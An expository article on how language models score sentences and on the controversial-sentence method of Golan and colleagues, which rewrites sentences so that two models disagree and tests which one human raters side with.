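# Sentences written to make two language models disagree, as a test of likelihood-based metrics

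## How language models score a sentence, and how those scores are used

In a controversial sentence pair, one language model assigns a higher probability to the first sentence and another assigns a higher probability to the second. At least one model's ranking must be wrong, and people can settle which by choosing the sentence they find more likely to occur. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, built hundreds of such pairs, many of them by rewriting ordinary sentences word by word, and showed them to human raters. The newest models they tested date from around 2019, the year of OpenAI's GPT-2, and are long obsolete. But the pairs also test likelihood-based metrics, which researchers still use. These metrics use a language model's probabilities to measure how good a text is, or how much grammar a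 model has learned.

### From words to a number

A language model assigns a probability to any sequence of words. It should give an ordinary English sentence a much higher probability than the same words in a jumbled order, and a model that has learned anything from its training text usually does.

In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Words and Tokens*, give two reasons for using pieces. Some writing systems, such as Chinese and Thai, don't put spaces between words, so it is unclear what the words are. The number of different words also keeps growing as more text is collected, so a model with a list of whole words would keep encountering words that aren't on it. The lists differ between models, so "beehive" may be one token in one model and two tokens, "bee" and "hive", in another.

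A left-to-right model, such as GPT-2, predicts each token from the tokens before it. The chain rule of probability turns these predictions into a probability for the whole sentence. For three words:

P(w₁, w₂, w₃) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂)

The upright bar means "given". Take the sentence "Dogs chase cats", with one token per word and invented numbers. Suppose the model gives "Dogs" a probability of 0.01 as an opening word, "chase" a probability of 0.05 after "Dogs", and "cats" a probability of 0.2 after "Dogs chase". The sentence then has a probability of 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. (A real model would usually add a factor for the sentence ending there.)

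Products like this get very small very fast, small enough that a computer rounds them to zero. So everyone works with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. The log-probability of a sentence is the logarithm of its probability, here the natural logarithm:

log P = −4.61 − 3.00 − 1.61 = −9.21 (the terms are rounded)

A log-probability closer to zero means a more probable sentence, but the number is not very informative until it is compared with another sentence's. GPT-2 gave "Then attach them with the supplied wood screws", one of the sentences that Golan and colleagues took from a corpus, a log-probability of −34.84, which is less than one chance in a quadrillion. Nothing is wrong with the sentence, but there are so many ways to put eight words in a row that each gets a tiny share of the probability.

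Length gets in the way of that comparison, since every extra token makes the total smaller. Perplexity corrects for it. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp(−(log P) / N)

With N = 3 tokens, the example gives exp(9.21 / 3) = exp(3.07), or about 21.5. The model is, in effect, choosing among that many equally likely words at each step. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, illustrate this with a language of three colour words. If a model gives each colour a probability of one third, its perplexity on any text is exactly 3. If it gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, its perplexity on "red red red red blue" falls to 1.89.

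If "clouds" replaces the last word of the example, and the model gives it a probability of 0.0002 after "Dogs chase", the whole sentence has a probability of one in ten million, a log-probability of −16.12 and a perplexity of about 215. This one odd word makes the sentence a thousand times less probable and its perplexity ten times higher.

Perplexity depends on both the text and the model. Textbooks use it to compare models on the same text. Jurafsky and Martin report perplexities on a test set of 1.5 million words from the Wall Street Journal: 962 for a model that uses only how common each word is, 170 for one that also uses the previous word, and 109 for one that uses the previous two. The model with the lowest perplexity predicts the newspaper best, because perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. (The models must share a vocabulary for this comparison to work.) The uses described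 below instead compare different texts under the same model. They assume that a low perplexity means the text is good, which requires separate evidence.

### Masked models have no such product

A masked model predicts hidden tokens from the words on both sides. BERT is the best-known example, and RoBERTa is a later version of it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Masked Language Models* that training amounts to a fill-in-the-blank exercise, and that people use the finished models to interpret text rather than write it.

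Multiplying a masked model's predictions together, as one does for GPT-2, can give different probabilities for the same sentence, depending on the order in which one fills the blanks. *CONTESTS* (2024) has a toy example with a two-word sentence in which each word is either "y" or "n". Suppose a model works from right to left, giving the second word a 0.9 probability of being "y" and then giving the first word a 0.9 probability of being "y" as well. The sentence "y y" then has a probability of 0.81. If the same model works from left to right and gives each word a 0.1 probability of being "y", the sentence has a probability of 0.01.

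A masked model's training doesn't prevent its predictions from contradicting each other. Young, Chen and You (2023) explain why in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* by counting the probabilities each kind of model supplies. The toy language has four possible two-word sentences, whose probabilities must sum to one, so three numbers fix the whole distribution. A left-to-right model supplies exactly three, one for the first word and one for the second word after each possible first word, so its predictions cannot conflict. A masked model supplies four, even if only one word is hidden at a time, because it predicts each word given each value of the other. Since three numbers already fix the distribution, the fourth can conflict with them, and with real vocabularies the surplus is enormous. Young and colleagues also calculated what some of RoBERTa's predictions should be from its other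 predictions, then compared the results with the model's own figures. On average, the two differed by more than a factor of two.

A masked model does not directly give the probability of a whole sentence. Researchers instead use substitute scores such as the pseudo-log-likelihood, which is computed by hiding one token at a time and adding up the log-probabilities the model assigns to the hidden tokens.

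### What people do with the scores

Perplexity on generated text is most often used to measure fluency, by running a system's output through a fixed outside model. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) gives the rationale that text with a lower perplexity under GPT-2 is "more fluent and syntactically natural". On simplified scientific abstracts, Llama-3-8B's output had a perplexity of 16.06, while the smaller Phi-3-mini's was over 600, which the paper takes as a sign of severe incoherence.

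Scoring text with an outside model is most common in research on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it from left to right. Nobody can compute these models' own likelihoods exactly, and according to *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), perplexity under an outside model has become the standard metric for their output. It also takes little computation. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) notes that it requires only some samples and a single pass of the scoring model. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) and *RangeSWA* (2026) both use GPT-2 Large as the scorer, so this 2019 model was still in use in autumn 2026.

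Users of perplexity know that repetitive text scores well because it is easy to predict. *RangeSWA* therefore reports word variety and repeated four-word sequences next to perplexity. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) instead uses a single score, a measure of variety divided by the logarithm of perplexity. These corrections help with repetition, but the problem seems to be wider. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* describes four text generators that involve no training and produce incoherent text by design. They matched or beat trained models on perplexity, while their word variety looked normal. Well-formed text can also score badly. In a handful of continuations that *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) examines, the one with the worst perplexity was well formed but applied the word "carrot" to a sound.

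A second use is to test what a model has learned about grammar. Each test item is a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one controlled respect. Usually one is grammatical and the other is not, as with "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The pairing is meant to control for everything else that affects probability, above all meaning, length and word rarity. Without that control, an ungrammatical sentence can score higher than a grammatical one. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) show that GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. On properly matched pairs, the two models they tested in English chose correctly about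 80% of the time.

Some metrics score a translation or a summary by its probability. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes one called BARTScore. It uses BART, a model that turns an input text into an output text, and the score is the log-probability BART assigns to the output given the input. In one version the input is the source document, so a summary scores high if BART would have been likely to produce it from that document.

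All of these assume that more probable text is better, or at least more natural, though the grammar test needs this to hold only for sentences that are otherwise alike. Speech recognition offers some support for the assumption. In *Masked Language Model Scoring*, Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019) took a speech recogniser's 100 candidate transcripts for each recording, added a weighted language-model score to the recogniser's own score, and chose the transcript with the best total. With GPT-2 supplying the extra score, the word error rate on clean recordings fell from 7.26% to 5.30%. But the candidates were all attempts at the same recording, so they were similar, and the recogniser's score still counted. Fluency scores are used to compare texts that may have nothing in common, which is harder, and this result is only weak evidence that probability is a good guide there.

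### Two sentences at a time

Testing the assumption requires human judgments. Golan and colleagues collected them with a forced choice, in which each rater saw two sentences and chose the one they were more likely to encounter, in speech or writing. The alternative is to have people rate one sentence at a time, say from 1 to 7, but such ratings drift with context. A clumsy sentence looks better after five garbled ones than after five polished ones. A forced choice avoids this problem by giving each sentence a fixed comparison, and earlier work had found that such choices give considerably more statistical power than single ratings.

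Asking raters to choose between two sentences also lets their judgments be compared directly with a model's scores. A log-probability of −34.84 has no sensible conversion to a rating out of 7, but any two log-probabilities can be ranked, and a rater's choice ranks two sentences. A model predicts the choice correctly when it assigns the higher probability to the sentence the rater picks.

How often should a perfect model be right? Not always, since raters disagree among themselves and a model gives everyone the same answer. The noise ceiling is the best accuracy any model could reach given that disagreement. Golan and colleagues had ten raters for each set of pairs and put two bounds on the ceiling. For the lower bound, they predicted each rater's choice from the majority of the other nine. For the upper bound, they let the rater's own vote count in the majority as well. Suppose ten raters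 judge three pairs:

| Raters' votes | Majority of the other nine | Majority of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| 8 to 2 | 80% correct | 80% correct |
| 5 to 5 | 0% correct | 50% correct |
| Average | 60% | 77% |

In the second row, the majority favours the popular sentence whichever rater is left out, so the prediction is right for eight raters and wrong for two. In the last row, the raters are evenly split. Leaving out any one of them produces a five-to-four majority against that rater, so the prediction fails every time. With all ten votes included, there is a tie, and either answer matches the choice of half the raters. No model could score above 77% on these three pairs. A model that scored 55% would fall below even the lower bound, and if the gap persisted over many pairs, disagreement among raters could not explain it.

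This method scores a model fairly, but whether it can tell models apart depends on the sentences used. Golan and colleagues first tried random pairs of ordinary eight-word sentences from Reddit comments. The nine models mostly gave the higher probability to the same sentence, and their accuracies did not differ significantly. Even a table of two-word frequencies, one of the crudest language models, did quite well. When two models prefer the same sentence, each rater's choice agrees with both or neither, so adding raters cannot separate them. One of the models may still score sentences outside the sample very poorly. Finding such failures requires sentences on which the models disagree, and ordinary text supplies few of them.

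## How a sentence is rewritten so that two models disagree about it

If ordinary text rarely makes two models disagree, a computer can write sentences that do. The search for a controversial pair needs only the two models' scores, because at least one model must be wrong about the pair whichever sentence people prefer. (If people split evenly, the pair provides little evidence about either model.) Human raters are needed only once, after the search has finished.

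This saves a great deal of human labour, because a single step of the search can compare 29,157 versions of a sentence, too many for human raters to judge. Researchers also don't have to guess in advance where a model is weak.

However, the search misses mistakes that both models make, because the models agree on them. Models trained on similar text in similar ways probably share quite a few mistakes, and Golan and colleagues leave the search for those to future work. Doing well on controversial pairs therefore shows that a model is better than its rivals, which is a weaker result than showing that it matches people.

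### Image-quality measures, classifiers and chatbots

The idea of testing two theories where their predictions differ is old, and Golan and colleagues trace it to work on experimental design from the 1960s. Vision researchers later had computers build the test cases. In *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, Wang and Simoncelli (2008) wanted to compare measures of image quality, which score how bad a damaged copy of a photograph looks compared with the original. Researchers usually tested these measures by having people rate a database of damaged images and seeing which measure fitted the ratings best. Wang and Simoncelli objected that no database can cover all the possible images. Even one image for every combination of "low" and "high" pixel values would take 2ᴺ images for N pixels, which is more than 10³⁰ images for only 100 pixels.

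They introduce their alternative with a toy problem about contrast. One measure defines the contrast between a bright square and its darker background as the difference in brightness. A rival measure divides that difference by the brightness of the background. To use invented numbers, a square of brightness 20 on a background of 10 and a square of 100 on a background of 90 both have a difference of 10. The difference measure therefore rates the two contrasts as equal, while the ratio measure gives 1 and 0.11. If people see at once that one square stands out more, the difference measure has failed. The same test applies to the ratio measure, using squares of 20 on 10 and 180 on 90, which have equal ratios but differences of 10 and 90. The better measure is the one whose equally rated pairs look equal to people.

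For real images, a computer has to search for pairs that two measures disagree about. Wang and Simoncelli added noise to ten photographs at ten strengths. From each noisy image, a computer made two versions with the same mean squared error (the average squared difference between corresponding pixels), one with the best and one with the worst possible score on a newer measure called SSIM, which compares the structure of small patches. It then made two versions with the same SSIM, one with the lowest and one with the highest possible error. That gave 200 pairs, and five people, one of them an author, chose the better-looking image in each. With little noise they were guessing. With more noise, they could easily separate the images with equal error but did much worse on those with equal SSIM, so SSIM did better overall, although at the highest noise levels the five observers disagreed sharply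 with one another about the equal-SSIM pairs.

At each step, the computer worked out which small change to the pixels would alter one measure fastest, removed the part of that change that would affect the other measure, applied the rest, and then corrected any drift. A search like this can get stuck at a point that is only locally the best, so if people can't tell the two images apart, it may have missed a better pair. If they can, the measure that rates the images equal has failed. Wang and Simoncelli also warn that the images may look highly unnatural, and that both measures may fail, in which case there may be no winner. All of this also applies to sentences.

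Later versions dropped the synthesis and picked test cases from large collections. In *Group MAD Competition*, Ma et al. made 94,880 distorted images from 4,744 photographs and compared 16 image-quality models on the pairs that best distinguished them. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) applied the idea to image classifiers. It searches a large set of unlabeled images for those on which a classifier's prediction differs most from other classifiers' predictions. The harder it is to find a classifier's errors this way, the higher the classifier ranks. Picking test cases from a collection keeps them natural, but it can only find disagreements that the collection contains.

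Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, went back to synthesis, and away from natural images altogether. They began with an image of random noise and changed it gradually until one classifier saw a 7 in it and another saw a 3. To steer the search they needed a number for how far two models disagree. For an image x, with model A meant to see a 7 and model B a 3, they used

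score(x) = min { P_A(7), 1 − P_A(3), P_B(3), 1 − P_B(7) }

where P_A(7) is the probability, according to model A, that the image contains a 7. Suppose A gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.05 to a 3, while B gives 0.8 to a 3 and 0.1 to a 7. The four terms are 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, so the score is 0.8. Because the score is the smallest of the four, it is high only if both models are confident and each rules out the other's digit. Images had to reach 0.75 to count.

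Thirty people then judged 720 of these images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits, as a test of nine classifiers. The best predictor of their judgments was a generative classifier, which models what each digit looks like and picks the one that best accounts for the image. Classifiers trained only to tell digits apart mostly did worse, and none of the nine reached the noise ceiling. On the ordinary digits, the generative classifier did worse than the classifiers it had beaten. A second experiment, with small photographs of ten kinds of object, gave a similar result. A model whose training was partly generative came first overall, but a conventional classifier did best on the natural photographs. Good scores evidently don't carry over between familiar and strange images.

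Many of the images that two conventional classifiers labeled differently were unrecognizable to people. Both classifiers were wrong about these images, because people could answer "neither a 3 nor a 7". Someone choosing between two sentences has no such option, so one of the two models always agrees with their choice. The sentence version therefore needs more than one pair to expose errors in both models.

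*Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to eight chatbots, including the now superseded GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini-Pro. The researchers generated 30,000 prompts in each of four areas (science, mathematics, writing and code) and collected the chatbots' answers. For each of the 28 pairs of chatbots, software picked ten prompts per area, favouring those whose two answers differed most in meaning and penalising those that resembled prompts already picked. Without the penalty, four of the ten writing prompts were about poetry. Thirteen postgraduates judged the resulting 280 pairs of answers in each area, choosing the better answer or declaring a tie.

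The rankings used only ten well-chosen prompts per pair of chatbots. The overall ranking had the same top five, in the same order, as Chatbot Arena, a public site that relies on huge numbers of votes. In a separate test on mathematics with seven chatbots, the ranking matched their accuracy on a standard set of school problems, except that the bottom two were swapped. With prompts picked at random, the chatbot that should have come second came fifth.

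But this method loses the guarantee that made the idea attractive, that when two models disagree, at least one is wrong. Different answers don't contradict each other as opposite rankings do. Two stories about a lighthouse can have nothing in common and both be excellent, so Feng and colleagues let judges declare a tie. Some of the differences they found in mathematics were only different ways of solving a problem. The guarantee still holds for language models that score sentences, because the scores put any two sentences in order.

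### A first attempt at sentences

Sentences are harder to adjust than images because a word can't be changed slightly, the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. There are no small steps from "dog" to "cat", and so no gradient to follow. A program has to try different words and check how the scores change.

In her MIT master's thesis, *Synthesizing controversial sentences for testing the brain-predictivity of language models*, Rakocevic (2021) rewrote sentences to make five models disagree, among them GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Her program picked a random position in a sentence and tried replacing, deleting or inserting a word. It kept the change if the models' predictions for the next word, averaged along the sentence, moved further apart. The disagreement rose and then levelled off, but the sentences became incoherent. For example, "She is also nicer when we are both alone" turned into "children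 affairs also Harry swell ahead when family are civil expression were".

Rakocevic tried several ways of choosing the candidate words. Candidates from BERT fit their context better, but many were dull ("the", "a", "and"), and she suspected that words probable under any model were limiting the disagreement. The procedure also allowed a sentence to become improbable under all five models at once, as long as the pattern of surprisal differed between them, and the worst results were word salad. The thesis did not test the sentences on people. Such a test would probably have shown little about the worst ones, since raters could do little except reject them.

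### The constrained search

Golan and Kriegeskorte then took the idea from images to sentences, together with Matthew Siegelman and Christopher Baldassano, in the study whose journal version appeared in September 2023. Their search works on two models at a time and gives them different jobs. The accepting model must rate the rewrite at least as probable as the original. The rejecting model's probability for it goes as low as possible. Writing n for the original and s for the rewrite, the problem is:

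minimise log p(s | rejecting model)

subject to log p(s | accepting model) ≥ log p(n | accepting model)

Rakocevic's procedure lacked the second line, which sets a floor so that the sentence can get worse only in ways the accepting model does not detect. This rules out most word salad if that model is good, but much less if it is a table of two-word frequencies.

The originals are sentences of eight different words from Reddit comments. Each rewrite also has eight words, which avoids most of the problems that length causes when comparing log-probabilities. Replacements come from a shared list of 29,157 words, because some of the nine models process only whole words and can't score one that was missing from their training data, whereas GPT-2 and BERT can build any word from pieces. To make the list, Golan and colleagues took a database of word frequencies and removed every word that appeared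 fewer than 300 times in 300 million words of text, so that the remaining words would be common enough in every model's training data.

Eight positions and 29,157 words allow about 5 × 10³⁵ sequences, far too many to check. The search therefore changes one word at a time:

1. Pick one of the eight positions, in an order that is random except that no position gets another turn until all of them have had the same number.
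2. Try the words on the list in that position, leaving out words already in the sentence. (An exception covers 42 determiners and prepositions such as "the" and "with", which may repeat.)
3. Among the sentences that satisfy the constraint, keep the one with the lowest log-probability under the rejecting model, provided it is lower than the current sentence's.
4. Stop when eight attempts in a row have found no improvement, which is roughly one full pass over the sentence.

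Here is one such step, with invented numbers and only three candidate words:

| Sentence | Accepting model | Rejecting model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −40 | −42 | |
| With word A | −39.5 | −47 | allowed, and chosen |
| With word B | −41 | −60 | breaks the constraint |
| With word C | −38 | −44 | allowed, but a smaller drop |

Word B would lower the rejecting model's score by 18, by far the most. But it also lowers the accepting model's score from −40 to −41, so both models assign the sentence a lower probability and don't disagree much about it. Words A and C both satisfy the constraint that the accepting model's score must not fall below the original. The search picks A because it gives the rejecting model a score of −47, lower than the −44 from C. C raises the accepting model's score more, but that doesn't affect the choice once the constraint is met.

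At the next position, the search starts from the sentence with word A, and a new word must bring the rejecting model's score below −47. The accepting model's floor stays at −40, its score for the original sentence. A candidate that scores −39.9 with the accepting model and −55 with the rejecting model would therefore pass, even though the accepting model gives it a slightly lower probability than the sentence it replaces. If one replacement raises the accepting model's score, a later one can lower it again, as long as it doesn't fall below −40.

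The published results suggest that the search mostly lowers the rejecting model's log-probability and barely raises the accepting model's. Golan and colleagues print nine original–rewrite pairs, one for each model, chosen because the accepting model went badly wrong on them. In eight of the nine, the accepting model's log-probability is less than 1 higher for the rewrite than for the original, while the rejecting model's is lower by about 5 to 55. BERT, for example, gave "There were no guns in the Bronze Age" −48.48 and "There is rich finds from the Bronze Age" −48.46. BERT ranks the ungrammatical rewrite first, but the gap is so small that it is fairer to say it rates the two as equal, which is still a mistake.

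Because the search changes one word at a time, it can miss a better sentence that is two changes away. Turning "the dog barks" into "the dogs bark" takes two swaps, and the search can make the second only if the halfway sentence, "the dogs barks", satisfies the constraint and improves on the current score. Golan and colleagues call the procedure "highly local" and report that its success depended a good deal on the original sentence.

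### Shortcuts for the slower models

Only four of the nine models score sentences quickly enough for the search to try all 29,157 words at every step: the two-word and three-word frequency tables, and two older kinds of neural network that read one word after another. For the other five, the search tries only some of the words.

When one of the models is GPT-2, the search considers only words to which GPT-2 gives a log-probability of at least −10 (about 1 in 22,000) given the preceding words. If fewer than ten words pass, the threshold drops by 5 at a time until ten do. This filter probably makes the models disagree less about some sentences than they otherwise would. When GPT-2 is the model meant to reject the sentence, the search needs words that GPT-2 rates as unlikely, but the filter removes the least likely ones.

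Masked models are even slower, because Golan and colleagues score a sentence by starting with every word hidden, filling the words in one at a time, and averaging over 100 random orders. An eight-word sentence therefore takes about 800 predictions, and trying every word on the list for a single swap would take more than 23 million. However, when only one word is hidden, a masked model can give a probability for every possible filler at once. These probabilities roughly indicate how probable the whole sentence will be, so the search uses them to decide which words to evaluate fully.

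The program uses a straight line to predict the sentence score from a filler's log-probability. It computes the full sentence score for the current word and for the model's most and least probable fillers, then fits a line to the three points. Say their filler log-probabilities are −3, −1 and −15, and the sentence scores are −42, −40 and −60. The line then predicts a sentence score of about −50 for a filler at −8. The program predicts a score for every word on the list and computes the real score of the most promising one. If that score is an improvement, the word goes in and the search moves to another position. If not, the program refits the line with the extra point and tries again, up to five failures.

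With a masked model, the search takes the first word that works, whereas with a fast model it takes the best word on the list. The search still uses actual scores to decide whether a word goes in, and the two models do disagree about every finished pair, though perhaps less strongly than if the search had been full. This makes comparisons between models slightly uneven, but it is hard to say which models benefit.

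### From one rewrite to a triplet

After the search finishes, the two models swap roles and the search runs again from the same original. This produces a triplet of the original n, a rewrite s₁ that is less probable than n under model 1, and a rewrite s₂ that is less probable than n under model 2. Golan and colleagues illustrate the process with two originals. The last column counts how many of the eight words differ from the original.

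| Original | Accepting model | Rejecting model | Rewrite | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luke has a ton of experience with winning | ELECTRA | GPT-2 | Nothing has a world of excitement and joys | 5 |
| Luke has a ton of experience with winning | GPT-2 | ELECTRA | Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling | 3 |
| I need to see how this played out | 3-gram | RoBERTa | You have to realize is that noise again | 7 |
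| I need to see how this played out | RoBERTa | 3-gram | I wait to see how it shakes out | 3 |

ELECTRA is a relative of BERT, and the 3-gram model predicts each word from the two before it. The 3-gram model's short context partly explains the third row. "You have to", "have to realize" and "is that noise" are all reasonable runs of three words, so a model limited to such runs is unlikely to give the whole sentence a low score. The sentence about Diddy is odd but good English, so ELECTRA's low score for it seems to be the mistake. "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys" is harder to defend as good English, although it has no obvious grammatical error.

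Each triplet gives three pairs to show to raters. If they choose n over s₁, model 2 is wrong, because it rated s₁ at least as high. If they choose n over s₂, model 1 is wrong. Both can happen in the same triplet, so two models can fail together even though every single pair has a winner. The third pair sets the two rewrites against each other, and the models are bound to disagree about that one too:

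model 1: p(s₂) ≥ p(n) > p(s₁)

model 2: p(s₁) ≥ p(n) > p(s₂)

Model 1 must assign s₂ a higher likelihood than s₁, and model 2 must do the reverse. In each line, the constraint ensures the first inequality and the search produces the second.

To measure how strongly a triplet divides its models, Golan and colleagues add up the two drops:

controversiality = log [ p(n | model 1) / p(s₁ | model 1) ] + log [ p(n | model 2) / p(s₂ | model 2) ]

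Suppose the original scores −42 under model 1 and −40 under model 2. If s₁ ends at −58 under model 1 and s₂ at −49 under model 2, the drops are 16 and 9, and the controversiality is their sum, 25. A triplet with drops of 24 and 1 would also score 25, although the score under one model barely falls. The score for images takes a minimum, so it would be low for such a triplet.

For each of the 36 pairs of models, the search produced 100 triplets, and Golan and colleagues kept ten. Originals that were less probable than average tended to give more controversial rewrites, so taking the ten highest-scoring triplets would have filled the experiment with odd originals. They therefore sorted the originals into ten equal bands of probability under each model and required the chosen ten to include exactly one original from each band under each model. Among the selections that met this condition, they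 took the one with the highest total controversiality. That left 360 triplets and 1,080 pairs of sentences.

The original sentences therefore range from common to unusual, but each rewrite comes from a search for disagreement between the models. The final selection then kept a tenth of the triplets, largely based on how strongly the models disagreed. An error rate on these pairs can show that a model has failings and how it compares with other models, but not how often it errs on sentences people actually write.

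### How minimal the pairs are

Each step of the search changes one word, but the changes add up, so most of the final pairs are not minimal pairs. For example, "You have to realize is that noise again" shares only the word "to" with its original. In the set of nine printed pairs that includes the Bronze Age example, between one and seven of the eight words differ, and the average is four. The pair with a single change is "This is why I will never understand boys" and the same sentence with "kiss" in place of "understand".

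Linguists compare sentences such as "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge", where the cause of a preference is obvious because only the grammar differs. The rewrites here are less controlled. Swapping "understand" for "kiss" changes what the sentence is about but not its grammar, while other rewrites change the grammar, the topic and the rarity of the words together. The search holds constant only the number of words and, very nearly, the accepting model's score. If raters then prefer the original, their choice shows that the accepting model missed something, but not what.

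Limiting the number of swaps, say to two, would produce closer pairs. But it would also give the models fewer ways to disagree, and many originals might yield no disagreement worth testing. Golan and colleagues wanted the strongest disagreements they could find, and a low limit would have made those harder to find.

### Why the rewrites don't have to keep their meaning

Researchers had already been editing text for years to make models fail, but they usually required the edits to preserve its meaning. The practice comes from image recognition, where researchers found that they could change a classifier's answer by altering a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice. Since the picture looks the same to people, the right answer must be the same, and the new answer must be wrong. Golan and colleagues point out that text can't be changed unnoticeably in this way, because a reader can see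 any change to a word or even a letter.

Attacks on text rely on edits that are supposed to preserve meaning, such as flipping a character or replacing a word with a synonym. If a program that sorts film reviews calls "a terrible film" negative and "an awful film" positive, it has made a mistake, and no rater has to confirm it. But swapping in a synonym can change the meaning, as when "a cheap trick" becomes "an inexpensive trick". According to later work that Golan and colleagues cite, many of these methods fail to preserve meaning. When that happens, the right answer may have changed along with the text, so an apparent model error may be a fault in the test.

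A controversial pair doesn't require the rewritten sentence to keep the original's meaning. The rewrite may mean something else or nothing at all, because the test is only whether it is at least as likely to occur as the original, which people judge directly. The search needs only two systems that score texts, so it also works on reward models. Each model takes a turn as the target, unlike in automated red-teaming, where one language model writes inputs meant to make another misbehave and a classifier picks out the successes. The search also needs no classifier to decide what counts as a failure.

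Synonym edits are still useful because they work on one model at a time, whereas a controversial pair needs a second model that doesn't make the same mistake as the first. They are also easier to interpret. If replacing "terrible" with "awful" changes a program's output, the cause is clear and someone can fix it. RoBERTa and a 3-gram model disagree about "You have to realize is that noise again", but seven words have changed in that sentence and any of them might be the cause.

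## Nine models ranked by human choices between disputed sentences

Golan and colleagues asked human raters to judge disagreements among nine models, which range from a table of two-word frequencies to GPT-2. Five are transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, and can relate any word in a text directly to any other. The two older networks, a recurrent network (RNN) and an LSTM, carry forward a summary of the preceding words.

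| Model | What it learned to do |
|---|---|
| 2-gram, 3-gram | Predict a word from the one or two words before it |
| RNN, LSTM | Predict a word from all the words before it |
| GPT-2 | Predict a token from all the tokens before it |
| BERT | Fill in hidden tokens, and judge whether one sentence follows another |
| RoBERTa | Fill in hidden tokens, with BERT's design but more text and longer training |
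| XLM | Fill in hidden tokens and predict the next one, in several languages |
| ELECTRA | Spot tokens that a second network has swapped in |

Golan's team trained the first four models on the same 300 million words of Reddit comments, Wikipedia articles, free online books and local news. It used pretrained versions of the five transformers, each with its own training text.

### A hundred raters, 165 choices each

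The raters were 100 native English speakers in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a site that finds people for online studies. Each group of ten raters had its own set of sentences. For each of the 36 pairs of models, a rater saw one pair of real sentences, two pairs that set an original against a rewrite, and one pair of rewrites, for a total of 144 trials. Another nine trials used ordinary sentences paired at random, and twelve were attention checks. No rater saw the same sentence twice.

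On every trial, the rater picked the sentence they were "more likely to encounter in the world, as either speech or written text". They also said whether they were somewhat confident, confident or very confident.

The instructions gave raters two examples of how to choose the more probable sentence. In one, "I should drink some water before we go" is more probable than a sentence about puppies riding on horses, because people drink water more often than puppies ride horses. In the other, a grammatical sentence is more probable than one with a missing word. "Probable" therefore covered both how common a situation is and whether the sentence is well formed, and raters had to decide how to weigh the two when they conflicted.

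Each attention check paired a real sentence with a scrambled version of it. Raters had to choose the real sentence at least 11 times out of 12, which someone clicking at random would manage about 0.3% of the time. Twenty-one people failed, about one in six of all participants, and Golan and colleagues replaced them. Otherwise the noise ceiling would have been lower, because random clicks would have counted as disagreement between raters.

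Each of the ten groups judged different sentences, so the study amounts to ten small experiments. The significance tests compared models across the groups, with a correction for the number of comparisons. A gap between two models that depended on one odd batch of sentences or group of people would be unlikely to be statistically significant.

### Random pairs leave nothing to decide

On average, two models preferred the same sentence in 84.5% of the 90 randomly formed sentence pairs. Agreement was lowest between GPT-2 and the RNN, at 75.6%, and highest between GPT-2 and RoBERTa, at 93.3%.

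GPT-2 and RoBERTa therefore disagreed about only six pairs. Even if every rater had agreed with GPT-2 on all six, its accuracy would have exceeded RoBERTa's by less than seven percentage points. All nine models beat chance, no two differed significantly, and none was significantly below the noise ceiling.

Predictable sentences also seem to produce agreement inside the models. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) compared many language models' internal representations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a sentence. The representations were most alike for conventional sentences about everyday actions, such as sitting in a chair. After controlling for the other sentence properties tested, log-probability was the strongest predictor of agreement, though the correlation was only 0.19.

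### Real sentences that two models rank differently

A large enough collection does contain some ordinary sentences that models disagree on. Golan and colleagues scored 231,725 eight-word Reddit sentences with all nine models. They converted each model's scores to ranks, from 0 for its least probable sentence to 1 for its most probable. Ranks make the models comparable even if one gives much lower log-probabilities overall.

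Next they discarded every sentence that all nine models placed in the same half of the ranking. That left 85,749 sentences, which can form about 3.7 billion pairs. From these, an optimisation program chose ten pairs for each pair of models. Writing r for the rank, it looked for sentences s₁ and s₂ that

minimise r(s₁ | model 1) + r(s₂ | model 2)

subject to r(s₁ | model 2) ≥ 0.5 and r(s₂ | model 1) ≥ 0.5

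Model 1 thus ranks s₁ near the bottom and s₂ in the top half, while model 2 does the opposite. The program chose all 360 pairs together and used each sentence only once.

One of these pairs set GPT-2 against ELECTRA:

| Sentence | GPT-2 | ELECTRA | Raters who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust is generally caused by salt and sand | −50.72 | −38.54 | 10 |
| Where is Vernon Roche when you need him | −32.26 | −58.26 | 0 |

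GPT-2 did badly on this pair, but its preference is not absurd. Vernon Roche is a character in the Witcher video games, and people who have never heard of him have little reason to expect a sentence about him. The sentences come from Reddit, and nobody measured which kind of remark is more common. A model "fails" here when its preference doesn't match what ten people expect, which isn't quite the same as misjudging how often such sentences occur in English.

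The experiment scored each model only on the pairs chosen to set it against a rival. Every human choice on such a pair counts for one model and against the other, so the nine accuracies must average exactly 50%. An accuracy below 50% means that people chose the rival's preferred sentence more often than the model's. Such a model can still beat chance on other sentences, as the bigram model, which came last here, did on the random pairs.

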